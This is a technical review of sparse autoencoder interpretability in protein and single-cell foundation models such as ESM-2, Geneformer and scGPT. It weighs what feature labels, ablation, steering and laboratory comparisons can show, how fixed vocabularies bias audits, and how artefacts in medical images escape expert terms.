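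Setlur and colleagues tested several kinds of label that no database supplies. One is position, such as being near the start of the chain. Another is a sequence pattern, which they found by running a standard motif-finding program on the places where a feature was most active. Their main addition is the protein's local geometry. For each amino acid, they took a window of 21 amino acids centred on it and calculated 44 numbers. Most describe how the backbone bends, twists and packs in that window, and a few describe the mix of amino acids.

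### How much does geometry explain?

Setlur and colleagues count a feature as annotated if at least one kind of label predicts its active positions significantly better than chance.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features annotated by any method | 86.5% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| By geometry | 84.4% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| By sequence position | 62.2% | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| By sequence pattern | 69.3% | 77.6% | 77.2% |
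| By an InterPro label on the same amino acids | 42.0% | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| Share of the geometric annotations with a strong prediction | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.6% |

Most of the annotations behind the 93.5% figure for the fourth layer are far too weak to serve as labels. The researchers scored how well geometry predicts where a feature is active, using the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly the average precision as the threshold varies. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.01, because a typical feature is active on only about 1% of a protein's amino acids. A score of 0.1 is ten times better than guessing, but most of the predicted activations are still wrong.

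In the fourth layer, 82% of the features with a geometric annotation scored below 0.3 on proteins held out from training, and only 6% (about 575 features, or 5.6% of the dictionary) scored above 0.6. Setlur and colleagues concentrate on the features that scored above 0.3.

The significance test may also let too many chance matches pass, because it shuffles a feature's active positions one amino acid at a time within each protein. The problem is likely to be serious here, because the windows of 21 amino acids overlap almost completely between neighbours, giving them nearly the same geometry. For the fourth layer, the researchers also retrained the classifiers on shuffled data, which removed only about 0.3% of the significant features. This rules out overfitting as the main explanation, but shuffling whole stretches would be a stricter test.

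The share of features left unlabelled depends heavily on the rule for matching a feature to a label, ranging from almost none under a lenient rule to the great majority under a strict one. In the InterPro row, 61.5% of the features in one layer have a significant label, whereas Simon and Zou labelled at most 25% of the features in any layer of the same network. The dictionaries and databases differ, as does the standard for a match.

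Setlur and colleagues also warn that their method may be circular. The backbone shapes come from AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and those of its relatives. ESM-2 also learned from sequences. If AlphaFold always predicts a certain shape from a certain sequence pattern, any feature that responds to the pattern will match the shape, whether or not ESM-2 represents anything about structure. This problem remains even if the predicted structures are accurate, because a real structure also depends on the sequence. They may well be accurate, as AlphaFold's median confidence for Swiss-Prot proteins is about 91 out of 100.

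The researchers have some evidence that the matches involve more than sequence. Earlier work found that protein models' internal activity reflects which amino acids touch in the folded protein. In the strongest geometric annotations, the classifiers relied mostly on backbone shape rather than the mix of amino acids. The researchers also checked a small set of features against structures determined by experiment, which guards against AlphaFold's errors. Separating shape from sequence would require proteins with similar shapes but unrelated sequences. A feature for the shape should be active on all of them, while a feature for a sequence pattern should be active on only some.

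Experiments on unfamiliar proteins come closer to that test. Setlur and colleagues ran their autoencoders on 50,000 protein families known only from DNA collected in the environment. In the fourth layer, 78% of the features were active on at least some of these proteins. But the geometric rule learned from Swiss-Prot typically still worked, with a median score above 0.5, for only 376 features, or 3.7% of the dictionary. In a related check, Silberg and colleagues aligned structures and found that 615 of 10,240 features marked consistently similar shapes in such proteins. These features are unlikely to be noise, since they mark the same shape in proteins that were not used to choose their label. The rest may still respond to something real, such as a sequence pattern with no fixed shape.

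### Do language-model descriptions add anything new?

Simon and Zou tested Claude's descriptions of 1,200 randomly chosen features. The median correlation between predicted and real activation was 0.72, so for a typical feature the predictions accounted for about half the variance. Among their published examples, the description of the Nudix feature had the highest correlation, at 0.98, and the description of the unlabelled glycosyltransferase feature had a correlation of 0.80.

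How well a database term fitted a feature was barely correlated with how well the feature's description worked, with a correlation of 0.11. This is good evidence that many unlabelled features are not noise, because a description of an arbitrary set of proteins should not predict anything about new ones.

The test was fairly easy, though. Simon and Zou chose proteins from the full range of activation, including about ten near the maximum and ten at zero for each feature. Telling those two groups apart is enough for a high correlation. In an ordinary sample, nearly all proteins would be at or near zero, and a vague description would produce many false positives. Simon and Zou also left out features that were strongly active on fewer than 20 proteins, and these may include some of the most unusual features.

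Claude had much more information than the sequence. For every protein it received the name, species, protein family, enzyme class and a written account of the function, both when it wrote the description and when it made the predictions. The F1 scoring did not use most of these fields. A feature can therefore match none of the scored terms and still get an accurate description, because the relevant fact is in a Swiss-Prot field that the scoring left out. The glycosyltransferase feature appears to be such a case.

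The test also doesn't check where in a protein a feature is active. According to Claude's description, the feature that almost perfectly matches the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors is active on the loops outside the cell where these proteins bind nutrients. This description is much more specific than the Swiss-Prot term and may be right, but the score of 0.73 would be the same if the feature were active on some other part of the barrel.

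*ESMC SAE Features* also relies on existing knowledge, describing features in terms of named protein families and established ideas. Feature 0 is mainly a Nudix feature, and the table relates it to several families of Nudix enzymes. Feature 7 marks one position in every seven along coiled coils, where helices wind around each other. Swiss-Prot has a term for coiled coils but not for that position, so the description is more specific than the database term, although the seven-position pattern is textbook biochemistry.

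Other entries combine several patterns. Feature 9, according to its description, responds to collagen repeats, helices that cross membranes, and stretches rich in proline and glycine. These may share a property that has no name. The feature could equally be a mixture, or the language model could have listed whatever the top proteins happened to be.

Setlur and colleagues object that such descriptions depend on the existing literature about the proteins. If so, they will be least informative for proteins that nobody has studied, where the name is "uncharacterized protein" and the function field is blank. Simon and Zou's test could measure this dependence by giving Claude only the sequences, without names or functions. The drop in accuracy would show how much of the 0.72 came from facts that biologists had already written down.

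### How many are confirmed as new?

Simon and Zou write that ESM-2 learns coherent concepts that existing annotations do not capture, and that they found potentially new protein motifs. But the unlabelled features they discuss in most detail detect familiar things. Three detect glycosyltransferases, and another detects the hexapeptide beta helix, a spiral structure that occurs in proteins with very different functions and has no Swiss-Prot annotation.

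The results of Silberg and colleagues also extend known categories. They include the 491 missing CATH labels and at least 8,077 proteins from environmental samples, matched by structure to characterised ones. Setlur and colleagues mention that, in a further check from that work, a literature search aided by a language model found more specific subdomains for six of eight features. Biologists had already described what those six features marked, but in finer detail than the database's labels. The same may be true of the four features in the histidine kinase domain.

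Other claims of novelty still need experimental confirmation. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features that mark previously uncharacterised amino acids that may help nanobodies, a kind of small antibody, withstand heat. To confirm this, researchers would need to change those amino acids and measure whether the protein becomes less stable.

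None of the many thousands of unlabelled features in these studies has been confirmed as a new concept. Some may still be new concepts, since testing an unnamed pattern can take a laboratory months, whereas a script can look up a term in a fraction of a second. Candidates are also accumulating much faster than anyone can test them. Biohub's *ESM Atlas* gives feature activations for about 6.8 billion proteins, many of which have no annotation.

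## Does a label tell an auditor what the model does with the feature?

An auditor can learn from a label where a feature is active, but not what the model does with it. A feature might be active on every zinc finger in a database while the later layers don't use it, or use it for something else, such as predicting which species the protein comes from. The F1 score would be the same in all these cases because it doesn't involve the model's output. To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change it inside the running model and see how the output changes.

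Much of the evidence comes from Kendiukhov's atlas of features in Geneformer and scGPT, the two models of gene activity. Removing a labelled feature from Geneformer usually affected the model's output for the genes in the label more than for other genes. But when biologists turned down a gene regulator in real cells, the features that responded almost never matched the regulator's known targets. A pathway name on a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model represents how the pathway works.

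### Removing or amplifying a feature

A sparse autoencoder writes an activation as a sum of features, so researchers can change one part of the sum and leave the rest alone. Suppose a layer's activation is $h$, and one feature has strength $a_f$ and direction $d_f$. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\, a_f\, d_f$$

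and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If $\alpha$ is 5, the feature becomes five times as strong, which is a form of steering. If $\alpha$ is 0, the feature disappears, which is ablation. Simon and Zou steer by setting a feature to a fixed value instead, which also works where the feature was inactive.

Ablation shows whether the output depends on a feature, while steering shows whether strengthening the feature is enough to change the output. The results can differ, since a feature may have a large effect at five times its usual strength but hardly any at its usual strength.

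An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because other features may carry the same information. Kendiukhov removed eight groups of three related features from Geneformer and measured how much the features in the last layer changed. Removing three features from the same pathway together had only about 59% of the sum of their separate effects. Once two were gone, removing the third usually made little difference. Each group drew on layers 0, 5 and 11, so the later features may partly pass on information from the earlier one rather than duplicate it. Either way, a small effect from removing one feature does not show that the model doesn't use the information.

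Steering can also contradict what a correlation suggests. Kendiukhov took 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones and made them five times as strong in immature cells. If these features drove maturity in the model, its output should have moved towards the gene activity of a mature cell. For nine of the 14, it moved away on average. All three features in the last layer moved every cell towards maturity, while all four in layer 11 moved most cells away from it. The shifts were tiny, at most 0.003 in cosine similarity, so they may have no biological importance, but the correlation with maturity did not predict their direction.

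### Removing 50 labelled features from Geneformer

In the atlas, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's were labelled overall. The share varied by layer, from 45.4% to 58.6% in Geneformer and from 28.7% to 33.9% in scGPT.

Kendiukhov then chose 50 features with many labels from layer 11 of Geneformer and removed them one at a time in 200 cells. The measure of success compares the average change in the model's output scores for genes in the feature's label with the average change for all other genes:

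$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\bar{\Delta}_{\text{labelled genes}}|}{|\bar{\Delta}_{\text{other genes}}|}$$

The median ratio was 2.36, so for a typical feature the effect on the labelled genes was a little over twice the effect on the others. The ratio was above 2 for 30 of the 50 features and above 10 for six.

The highest ratio, 114.5, belongs to a feature labelled as a negative regulator of cell differentiation. Removing it changed the scores of the labelled genes by −0.208 and those of other genes by only 0.002. Removing another feature, labelled "mitotic spindle microtubules", changed the scores of its labelled genes by −2.799, more than 13 times as much, but its ratio was only 7.6 because the scores of other genes also changed by −0.367. The ratio measures how selective a feature is, so an auditor looking for the features that affect the output most should look at the changes themselves.

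A second feature in the same layer also has the label "mitotic spindle microtubules". Removing that one raised the scores of the labelled genes by 0.672. The two features have opposite effects, and an auditor could not tell from the label which is which.

Some of the specificity comes from the way the features got their labels. Only 32 of the 4,608 features are active at any one gene, so in a cell with about 2,000 active genes, the average feature is active at about 14 of them. Removing a feature has no direct effect at the other genes, where it was already zero. Since the labels come from the genes where a feature is most active, removing the feature will tend to affect the labelled genes more even if the term itself is irrelevant. A fairer test would compare the labelled genes with unlabelled genes where the feature is equally active.

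The ratio can also exceed 1 by chance. Kendiukhov averaged the changes before taking absolute values, so increases and decreases cancel. If removing a feature changed 200 labelled genes and 1,800 other genes at random, the changes would cancel more completely in the larger group, and the typical ratio would be 3. The real effects do not look random, because nine of the ten most specific features lowered the scores of their labelled genes. But repeating the calculation with random gene sets of the same size as the labelled set would show how much of the 2.36 is due to chance.

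### Why the scGPT result is hard to use

The same experiment on layer 7 of scGPT showed no such effect. The median ratio was 0.98, and none of the 50 features exceeded 2. Kendiukhov distrusts this result because scGPT takes exact expression levels as input, and the pipeline had not saved them. The experiment gave every gene a level of 1.0 instead, which no real cell would have. This is a good reason to set the result aside, but it leaves the experiment with no support for scGPT's labels.

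A follow-up study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), removed features from both models and measured the changes in later features. The effects large enough to count averaged 1.40 standard deviations in scGPT and 1.05 in Geneformer, so the later layers of scGPT do depend on its features. But the study did not repeat the comparison between labelled genes and other genes, so it doesn't show that scGPT uses the features the way their labels suggest.

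### The same ablation under two labels

In the follow-up study, Kendiukhov also interprets some of these effects as biological processes. For example, removing a feature labelled "DNA repair" from Geneformer's first layer weakened a later feature for the kinetochore, which attaches chromosomes to the fibres that pull them apart. Kendiukhov thinks this reflects how real cells stop dividing when their DNA is damaged.

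But the atlas labels this feature as cell division, and its top genes include CDK1 and CDC20. Under that label, removing one cell-division feature weakened another, which is much less surprising. The measurement is the same under either label, so it can't show which interpretation is right. The feature matches so many database terms that either label is easy to defend, and it shares 113 terms with one of the features it affects.

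A label can also describe too little of what a feature does. Removing a first-layer feature labelled "Golgi organization" significantly changed 8,028 later features, about a tenth of all the features in the 17 layers above it. This could be because the Golgi apparatus, which packages proteins, matters to many processes in a cell, but the feature could also represent something more general.

Kendiukhov reports that when removing one feature affected another and both had labels, the two shared at least one term in 52.9% of cases. He considers this far above chance because there are thousands of terms. But the features chosen for removal were well annotated, and two features with more than a hundred terms each will often share one by chance. Shuffling the labels among features with similar numbers of terms would give the chance rate.

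### Three gene regulators out of 48

The most important test in the atlas compares the features with an experiment on living cells. Kendiukhov used data from a large experiment on a laboratory cell line with CRISPRi, a technique for turning down a chosen gene. Kendiukhov selected 100 of the targeted genes, including 48 for transcription factors, which are proteins that turn other genes up or down. For each gene, Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on 20 cells in which that gene was turned down and recorded which layer-11 features differed from those in untreated cells.

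If the features reflect how genes control each other, turning down a transcription factor should change features whose top genes are its targets. The known targets came from TRRUST, the database of regulators and the genes they control. Turning down a gene changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, with an average of about 2.5 features per gene. But the features that changed matched the known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the standard for success.

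The autoencoder had learned only from this cell line, which might explain the failure. Kendiukhov therefore trained new autoencoders on a mixture of activations from that line and from immune, kidney and lung cells, leaving Geneformer unchanged. In layer 11 the number of matches rose to five of 48 (10.4%), and in the other three layers tested it was zero, four and one.

No transcription factor passed with both layer-11 autoencoders. MAX, PHB2 and SRF passed only with the first, and five others passed only with the second. If each test used the usual cut-off of 0.05, two or three of 48 unrelated regulators would pass by chance, so all of the matches could be accidental.

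### What could explain the failure

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents which genes are active together but not which genes control which. An earlier study by the same author reached a similar conclusion from the attention weights of both models, without using an autoencoder. The conclusion is plausible because the model learned from snapshots of cells, where two genes that rise together look much the same whether one controls the other or a third gene controls both.

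The list of targets could also be the problem. Kendiukhov acknowledges that TRRUST contains only a fraction of the real relationships, and a regulator may control different genes in different cell types. A response to real targets missing from the list would count as a failure, as with gaps in protein annotations.

The follow-up study partly addresses this objection by comparing predictions with measured responses instead of TRRUST. Kendiukhov turned the effects between features into predictions about pairs of genes and checked 282,250 pairs against the CRISPRi data. The predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time, and the correlation between predicted and measured size was 0.038. Of 599 genes tested, only 36 (6.0%) had predicted targets that responded significantly more often than other genes, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

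Even an accuracy of 56.4% may be no better than guessing. If 80% of the predictions and 60% of the measured changes were decreases, predictions unrelated to the measurements would still be right 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4).

The test is very demanding, though. Each prediction pairs a gene from one feature's top ten with a gene from another's, so a single effect between two features can produce 100 predictions, few of which would be true even if the model represented regulation well. The poor result mainly shows that one cannot infer regulatory relationships by pairing the features' top genes.

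Geneformer may also contain the information but the autoencoder loses it. The layer-11 autoencoder accounts for 81.6% of the variance, so the information could be in the remainder. It could also be spread thinly over many features. Kendiukhov argues that the new autoencoders rule this out, but they differ from the old ones only in the cells used for training, with the same number of features and the same limit of 32 active at once. In Karvonen and colleagues' chess experiments, probes found almost every piece on the board from activations where the best single features matched the board poorly. Training a probe on Geneformer's full activations to predict each regulator's targets would test this explanation directly.

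The design of the experiment makes all three explanations harder to judge. Geneformer received cells in which the regulator was already turned down, so any change in the targets was already part of the input. A model with no information about regulation could have passed the test by carrying that change through. Hardly any regulators passed, perhaps because the targets changed too little to detect in 20 cells, or because the features are too broad to reflect a change in a few genes. A more informative test would lower the regulator in the input of a normal cell and check whether the model's predictions for the targets change.

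The CRISPRi results therefore give no reason to believe that Geneformer's labelled features represent gene regulation, but they are much weaker evidence that the model contains no information about gene regulation anywhere.

### What the unlabelled features do

Kendiukhov also looked for structure among Geneformer's unlabelled features in four layers. Only 2–3% formed clusters with similar top genes, such as genes for ribosomal proteins. But when Kendiukhov grouped all the features by how often they were active together, 95–98.5% of the unlabelled ones fell into groups that also contained labelled features.

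This second result is weaker than it looks because each layer has only 6 to 12 groups, which together contain 96–99.5% of its features, so almost any feature would share a group with labelled ones. Kendiukhov points this out and concludes only that most unlabelled features are probably not random noise, not that they are biologically meaningful. Even that conclusion needs more support, because the groups might well have included noisy features too.

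Later ablations provide some of that support. Kendiukhov removed each of the 4,065 regularly active features in layer 5 and counted how many later features changed. Of the 20 features whose removal changed the most later features, eight had no label. That is close to the roughly nine expected in a random 20, since about 46% of the layer's features had no label. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an unlabelled feature is unimportant. The experiment used only 20 cells per feature, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

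A different vocabulary also changes which features count as unlabelled. In the atlas, 99.0% of the features in layer 7 of scGPT were significantly associated with at least one of 56 cell types, while 32.4% matched a term in the gene databases. Many features without a pathway label may respond to cell type, although an association with one of 56 types is a lenient standard.

### Steering glycine in a protein model

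Proteins provide clearer evidence that some features do what their descriptions suggest. Collagen contains long stretches in which every third amino acid is glycine. Simon and Zou found three features in the smallest ESM-2 model that are active on the glycines in such repeats. To test these features, they gave the model a sequence of seven amino acids with a glycine in second place and the fifth amino acid hidden. In a repeat, the fifth would also be glycine.

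They then raised each feature at the visible glycine only. This increased the model's probability of glycine there and at the hidden position three places further on, where they had changed nothing. In longer sequences, the effect continued over several repeats and weakened with distance. The model therefore uses these features to predict a repeating pattern, as their activity in natural proteins suggested.

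For comparison, Simon and Zou steered three features that are active on glycine in general, including the two with F1 scores close to 1. Raising these features affected only the position being steered. So the two features that matched a term almost perfectly played a very limited role in the model's predictions.

Simon and Zou also took more care with the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses. They calculated it before changing the feature and added it back afterwards. If researchers leave it out and compare the result with a normal run, they measure the effect of poor reconstruction as well as that of the feature.

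The researchers chose glycine repeats because the result is easy to check, and they say that steering more complex concepts remains difficult. Anyone can see whether the probability of glycine has risen, but there is no equally simple test of whether a sequence has become more like a kinase. They also did not report removing the repeat features while the model processed real collagen sequences, which would show whether the model needs those features or only responds when their activation is increased.

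Steering a feature may be useful to engineers even if the feature's label is wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) examines steering as a way to design high-functioning protein variants from few measured examples. A better protein would show that changing the feature helped, but not that the label explains why.

### Features that go silent in damaged proteins

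Laboratory measurements are another way to test protein labels. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make many mutated versions of one protein and measure how well each still works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares such measurements with features that match functional annotations, such as "kinase domain" or "ATP binding site".

The method runs the normal protein and a version with one changed amino acid through the model, then counts the positions where a labelled feature is less active in the mutant. The more positions where activation dropped, the more function the protein lost in laboratory measurements. The autoencoder was not trained on any of these measurements. In five sets of measurements on kinases, the affected positions were concentrated in subdomain IX, where damage severely impairs the enzyme.

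Geneformer's features lacked this kind of agreement with experiment. A label such as "kinase domain" is more credible if the feature fades when the kinase stops working. But the feature went silent here because of the mutation, and the researchers did not switch it off directly. The result therefore shows that the feature responds to damage to the protein, but not that the model's predictions depend on the feature.

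The functional labels may also matter less than they seem to, because a harmful mutation could disturb many of the model's features at once, whether or not they are labelled. Counting the positions at which unlabelled features stop activating would test whether the labels help predict loss of function. If the unlabelled features predicted it as well as the labelled ones, the result would reflect ESM-2's general sensitivity to harmful mutations.

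### Which genes turn a feature on?

All these experiments follow a feature's effects or compare those effects with measurements. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what causes a feature to activate, using features that describe a whole cell in scGPT and a smaller model, scVI. Many genes may be unusually active in the cells that activate a feature without influencing it, so a list of those genes can be misleading.

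For each cell that strongly activated a feature, they found a similar cell that did not activate it at all. They then copied the level of one gene from the second cell into the first and ran the model again. With $c(x)$ for the feature's strength in the original cell and $\tilde{x}_l$ for the cell with gene $l$ replaced, the gene's score is

$$a_l = c(x) - c(\tilde{x}_l)$$

A high score means the feature depends on the gene. Each score is an average over the ten cells that activated the feature most, with three similar cells for each. Replacing the highest-scoring genes weakened the features more than replacing the genes whose levels differed most between the two groups of cells. Because the method changes one gene at a time, it may miss genes that matter only in combination.

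An immunologist then examined 20 features and 20 neurons from each model, without knowing which were which, and could interpret more of the features than the neurons. For nearly half of the features, neither the immunologist nor a pathway analysis found an interpretation. Their labels also sometimes differed. The immunologist labelled one scVI feature "activated antigen-presenting cells", while the best-matching pathway was the positive regulation of NF-κB signalling, a process that switches on immune genes.

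The gene scores are a better basis for a label because they come from an intervention, but they still don't show what the model does once the feature is active. Claye and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify cell types from scGPT's features. It was right 86% of the time, compared with 87% for a classifier that used the neurons. The features therefore preserve most of the information about cell type, but the classifier is a separate model, and scGPT may not use that information in the same way.

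### What an auditor may claim

| Evidence | What the auditor may claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The feature tends to be active where the term applies in these data | The match may be accidental, or the feature may respond to something that accompanies the term |
| Prediction on held-out data | The match should also hold for new inputs of the same kind | The model may not use the feature, and the match may fail on unfamiliar inputs |
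| Ablation or steering | Changing the feature changes the output in this way, for inputs like these | The effect may have nothing to do with the term, or the model's output may be wrong about the world |
| Agreement with experiment | The feature follows something that happens in real cells or proteins | The model's output may not depend on the feature |

Passing one of these tests does not imply passing the others. Many of Geneformer's labelled features affected the expected genes when ablated, but its features failed the comparison with CRISPRi. The kinase features agreed with laboratory measurements, but no one tested the effect of removing them from the model.

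Suppose a hospital uses a protein model to flag harmful mutations, and an auditor finds a feature labelled "kinase domain". If the feature finds kinases in held-out protein families, the auditor can say that the model detects them. To say that the model's warnings depend on this feature, the auditor would have to remove it and check that warnings change more for kinases than for other proteins on which the feature is equally active. The auditor would still need measurements on mutated kinases to show that the warnings are correct.

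## Does a fixed vocabulary steer an audit toward known concepts?

A fixed vocabulary does steer an audit toward known concepts, mainly after the autoencoder is trained. Most autoencoders learn without labels, so their dictionaries can contain features for concepts that nobody has named. Researchers then use the vocabulary to decide which inputs to scan, which dictionary to keep and which features to examine, and each decision favors what experts already know. Nobody seems to have measured how many unknown concepts an audit misses this way. Expert vocabularies also lack terms for scanner marks and other artefacts that can make a model fail, because they describe proteins or diseases rather than datasets.

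### Where known concepts get an advantage

Simon and Zou trained their autoencoders without annotations on 5 million sequences from UniRef50, which groups similar UniProt sequences. But they matched features to terms using 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot, which holds only about one in 430 of UniProt's sequences. They also left out proteins of 1,024 amino acids or more.

A feature for a protein family that curators have not yet reviewed may barely activate on the Swiss-Prot sample. The procedure also scales each feature by its maximum in that sample. Suppose a feature reaches a strength of 10 on such a family but never exceeds 1 on the Swiss-Prot proteins. Its weak activations on unrelated proteins will then count as full strength, and any label it gets will describe those proteins.

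The filter that removes rare terms favors long domains over short sites. To be kept, a term needed more than 10 regions or more than 1,500 amino acids in one half of the sample. A domain of 300 amino acids could pass with six regions, but a binding site of one amino acid needed eleven. Each half held 25,000 of Swiss-Prot's roughly 572,000 proteins, so a single-site term would need about 250 recorded sites in the whole database to have eleven in one half on average. The filter guards against chance matches, but it also removes the terms that biologists have recorded least.

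Simon and Zou used an even shorter list to choose one dictionary per layer from twenty candidates. They compared the candidates on a fifth of the validation proteins, where only 135 of the 433 terms were common enough to be included. The other 298 terms, and any patterns without a term, had no influence on the choice.

An experiment on images suggests that choosing an autoencoder by how many known concepts it covers can favour one that captures less of the network's activations. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) compared several autoencoders trained on DINOv3, an image network. A standard autoencoder left 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained and had a matching feature for 26% of the object categories in a set of labelled scenes. A Matryoshka autoencoder covered 41% of the categories but left 59%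 of the variance unexplained, and that missing variance may include concepts that have no label. Beattie and colleagues chose autoencoders by a different label-based measure, on which the standard autoencoder scores better than the Matryoshka one.

Scoring can also penalise a feature for being more specific than the vocabulary. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) found features in an image network for ship masts and for the blaze on a dog's face. Both were consistent across images, but the standard annotations of object parts did not mark masts, and the dog parts they marked were coarser than a blaze. An older measure of consistency would give both features a poor score because it checks how much a feature overlaps with an annotated part.

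One proposed measure needs no annotations. It takes the image regions that activate a feature and checks whether another network, DINOv2, has similar activations for all of them. Its rankings correlated positively with the interpretability ratings of all 38 volunteers, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. But the measure is limited by what DINOv2 can distinguish, so a feature for a pattern that DINOv2 misses may still get a poor score.

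Labels can also affect which features researchers present. Simon and Zou picked some of their opening examples for a significant match with Swiss-Prot, and their map of features highlights the 20 most common labels. They picked other examples for their spatial patterns, and their website also lets users browse by spatial pattern, so readers can still find unlabelled features. The first ablations in Geneformer had a stronger bias, because they covered only features with many labels and so didn't test what unlabelled features do.

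### Building the vocabulary into training

All of this happens after training, so a later researcher can go back to the same dictionary with different terms. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, instead use the vocabulary during training. They divide the dictionary into named features, each assigned to a term in advance, and free features for everything else. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{annot}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{annot}} + \lambda_{\text{axiom}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{axiom}}$$

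The first part is the usual reconstruction error. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{annot}}$ penalises wrong predictions of which terms apply to a protein. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{axiom}}$ penalises named features that contradict the relations in the Gene Ontology, for example when a narrower term does not fit inside the broader term above it. Both weights are 1.

The annotations and the ontology alone determine which direction in the activations each named feature detects, and the reconstruction error can change only the feature's strength. When Liu and colleagues let the reconstruction error change the direction as well, reconstruction improved slightly but the features became much worse at predicting their terms. They also found that the autoencoder tended to rely on the free features, so they forced a named feature to be at least as strong as the average free feature whenever its predicted probability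 was above 0.5.

They tested the method on the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, averaging over the three branches of the Gene Ontology:

| Method | Best F1 over all thresholds | AUC | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard autoencoder | 0.444 | 0.565 | 0.379 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.537 | 0.751 | 0.522 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.797 | 0.487 |

ProtSAE trained on the labels, so it should beat the standard autoencoder, which never saw them. The linear probe is a fairer comparison because it also trained on the labels, and ProtSAE beats it on two of the three measures. ProtSAE also reconstructs the activations about as well as other autoencoders. This is an improvement for someone who wants to find or steer a known function.

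When training ties features to vocabulary terms, a match between a named feature and its term is no longer evidence that the network represents the term as a separate unit. The named features also take up part of the dictionary. With one feature per term, the 21,356 terms in the biological-process data use more than half of the dictionary's 40,000 features. For cellular components, the share is only 9% (2,829 of 30,000).

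Missing annotations in the database also cause more harm here, because training counts them as a "no" and a named feature learns to stay inactive on proteins whose function nobody has recorded. Simon and Zou's Nudix feature could reveal a missing label because it had not trained on the labels, whereas a named feature trained on the same protein would have learned to reproduce the omission.

The free features could still be better for discovery, since the named ones may capture the known biology and leave the free ones to represent the rest. Liu and colleagues intend the free features for unknown concepts, but their experiments measure how well the method handles known terms. Whether it helps or hinders discovery is therefore an open question.

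### Well-studied proteins attract more labels

A vocabulary is also uneven, because biologists have studied some genes and proteins much more than others. Even in Swiss-Prot, direct evidence is uncommon. The Gene Ontology dataset that Liu and colleagues used keeps only proteins with experimental annotations, and it counts some statements by authors and curators as experimental. It contains 77,647 proteins, about one in seven of those in Swiss-Prot. The other Swiss-Prot proteins have annotations based on weaker evidence, often similarity to a studied protein, or no annotation at all. The dataset also covers fewer kinds of protein than its size suggests, since the 58,729 proteins with a biological-process term fall into only 9,463 groups of similar proteins.

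Some matches between features and labels are circular because the labels were inferred from sequence similarity. Suppose 45 enzymes carry the same label, but biologists tested only five of them and curators labelled the other 40 because their sequences were similar. A feature that detects the pattern these sequences share will have a perfect F1 score. But 40 of the 45 agreements show only that the model and the curators relied on the same similarity. Testing on held-out proteins does not help if their labels come from the same five experiments. An auditor could recalculate the score using only experimentally supported labels, since the Gene Ontology records the evidence for each label.

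In models of gene activity, how thoroughly genes have been studied affects which features get labels. If each of a feature's top 20 genes is annotated with a hundred terms, there are many chances for several genes to share one. A feature whose top 20 genes are little studied may match no terms, even if it represents an equally real process. The number of labels on a feature therefore partly measures how much biologists have published about its genes. To estimate this effect, researchers could swap annotations between genes that have similar numbers of terms and count how many labels remain.

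### Artefacts that no expert term describes

A more complete database would reduce these problems but still wouldn't describe how the data were collected. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an audit of a classifier whose training data show a drain in every case of pneumothorax, so the classifier can succeed by detecting the drain.

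Suppose an auditor compares this model's features with a list of lung diseases, image by image. If all the patients with pneumothorax in the data have drains and no other patients do, a feature that detects drains perfectly will have an F1 score of 1.0 for "pneumothorax". The auditor would label the drain feature "pneumothorax" and report that the model has learned the disease, although it may miss untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

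The audit in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* does not use a fixed list of concepts. An AI model examines the five X-rays on which a feature is most active, with the active areas highlighted. It rates the feature from 0, for clear evidence of pneumothorax, to 10, for a device, a border or another sign of how the image was made. Its instructions define a spurious cue as anything outside the pneumothorax, so the model must recognise a pneumothorax but does not need a term for every possible artefact.

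Differences between scanners can be harder to see. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) looked for them in a pathology model, using prostate tissue from patients whose cancer did or did not return within five years of surgery. They had two images of each of 8,141 tissue samples, made under different protocols. They trained an autoencoder with 3,840 features on both sets of images, then trained a linear classifier to identify an image's protocol from its features. They treated the features with the largest weights as suspected artefacts. Because both images in a pair show the same tissue, differences between patients cannot explain why the classifier works.

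Witte and colleagues then set between 2 and 3,500 of the suspected features to zero and trained another classifier on images from one protocol to predict relapse. They report that removing these features improved predictions on images from other protocols. The best number to remove depended on whether the images came from a protocol used in training. They say the features only partly separate biology from protocol, so removing many of them will also remove some biological information.

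This method needs a record of how each image was made, but no pathology terms. It cannot find an artefact that both protocols share. It would also be less reliable on ordinary hospital data, because hospitals often use different scanners for different patients, so the classifier could pick out features of the patients instead of the scanners.

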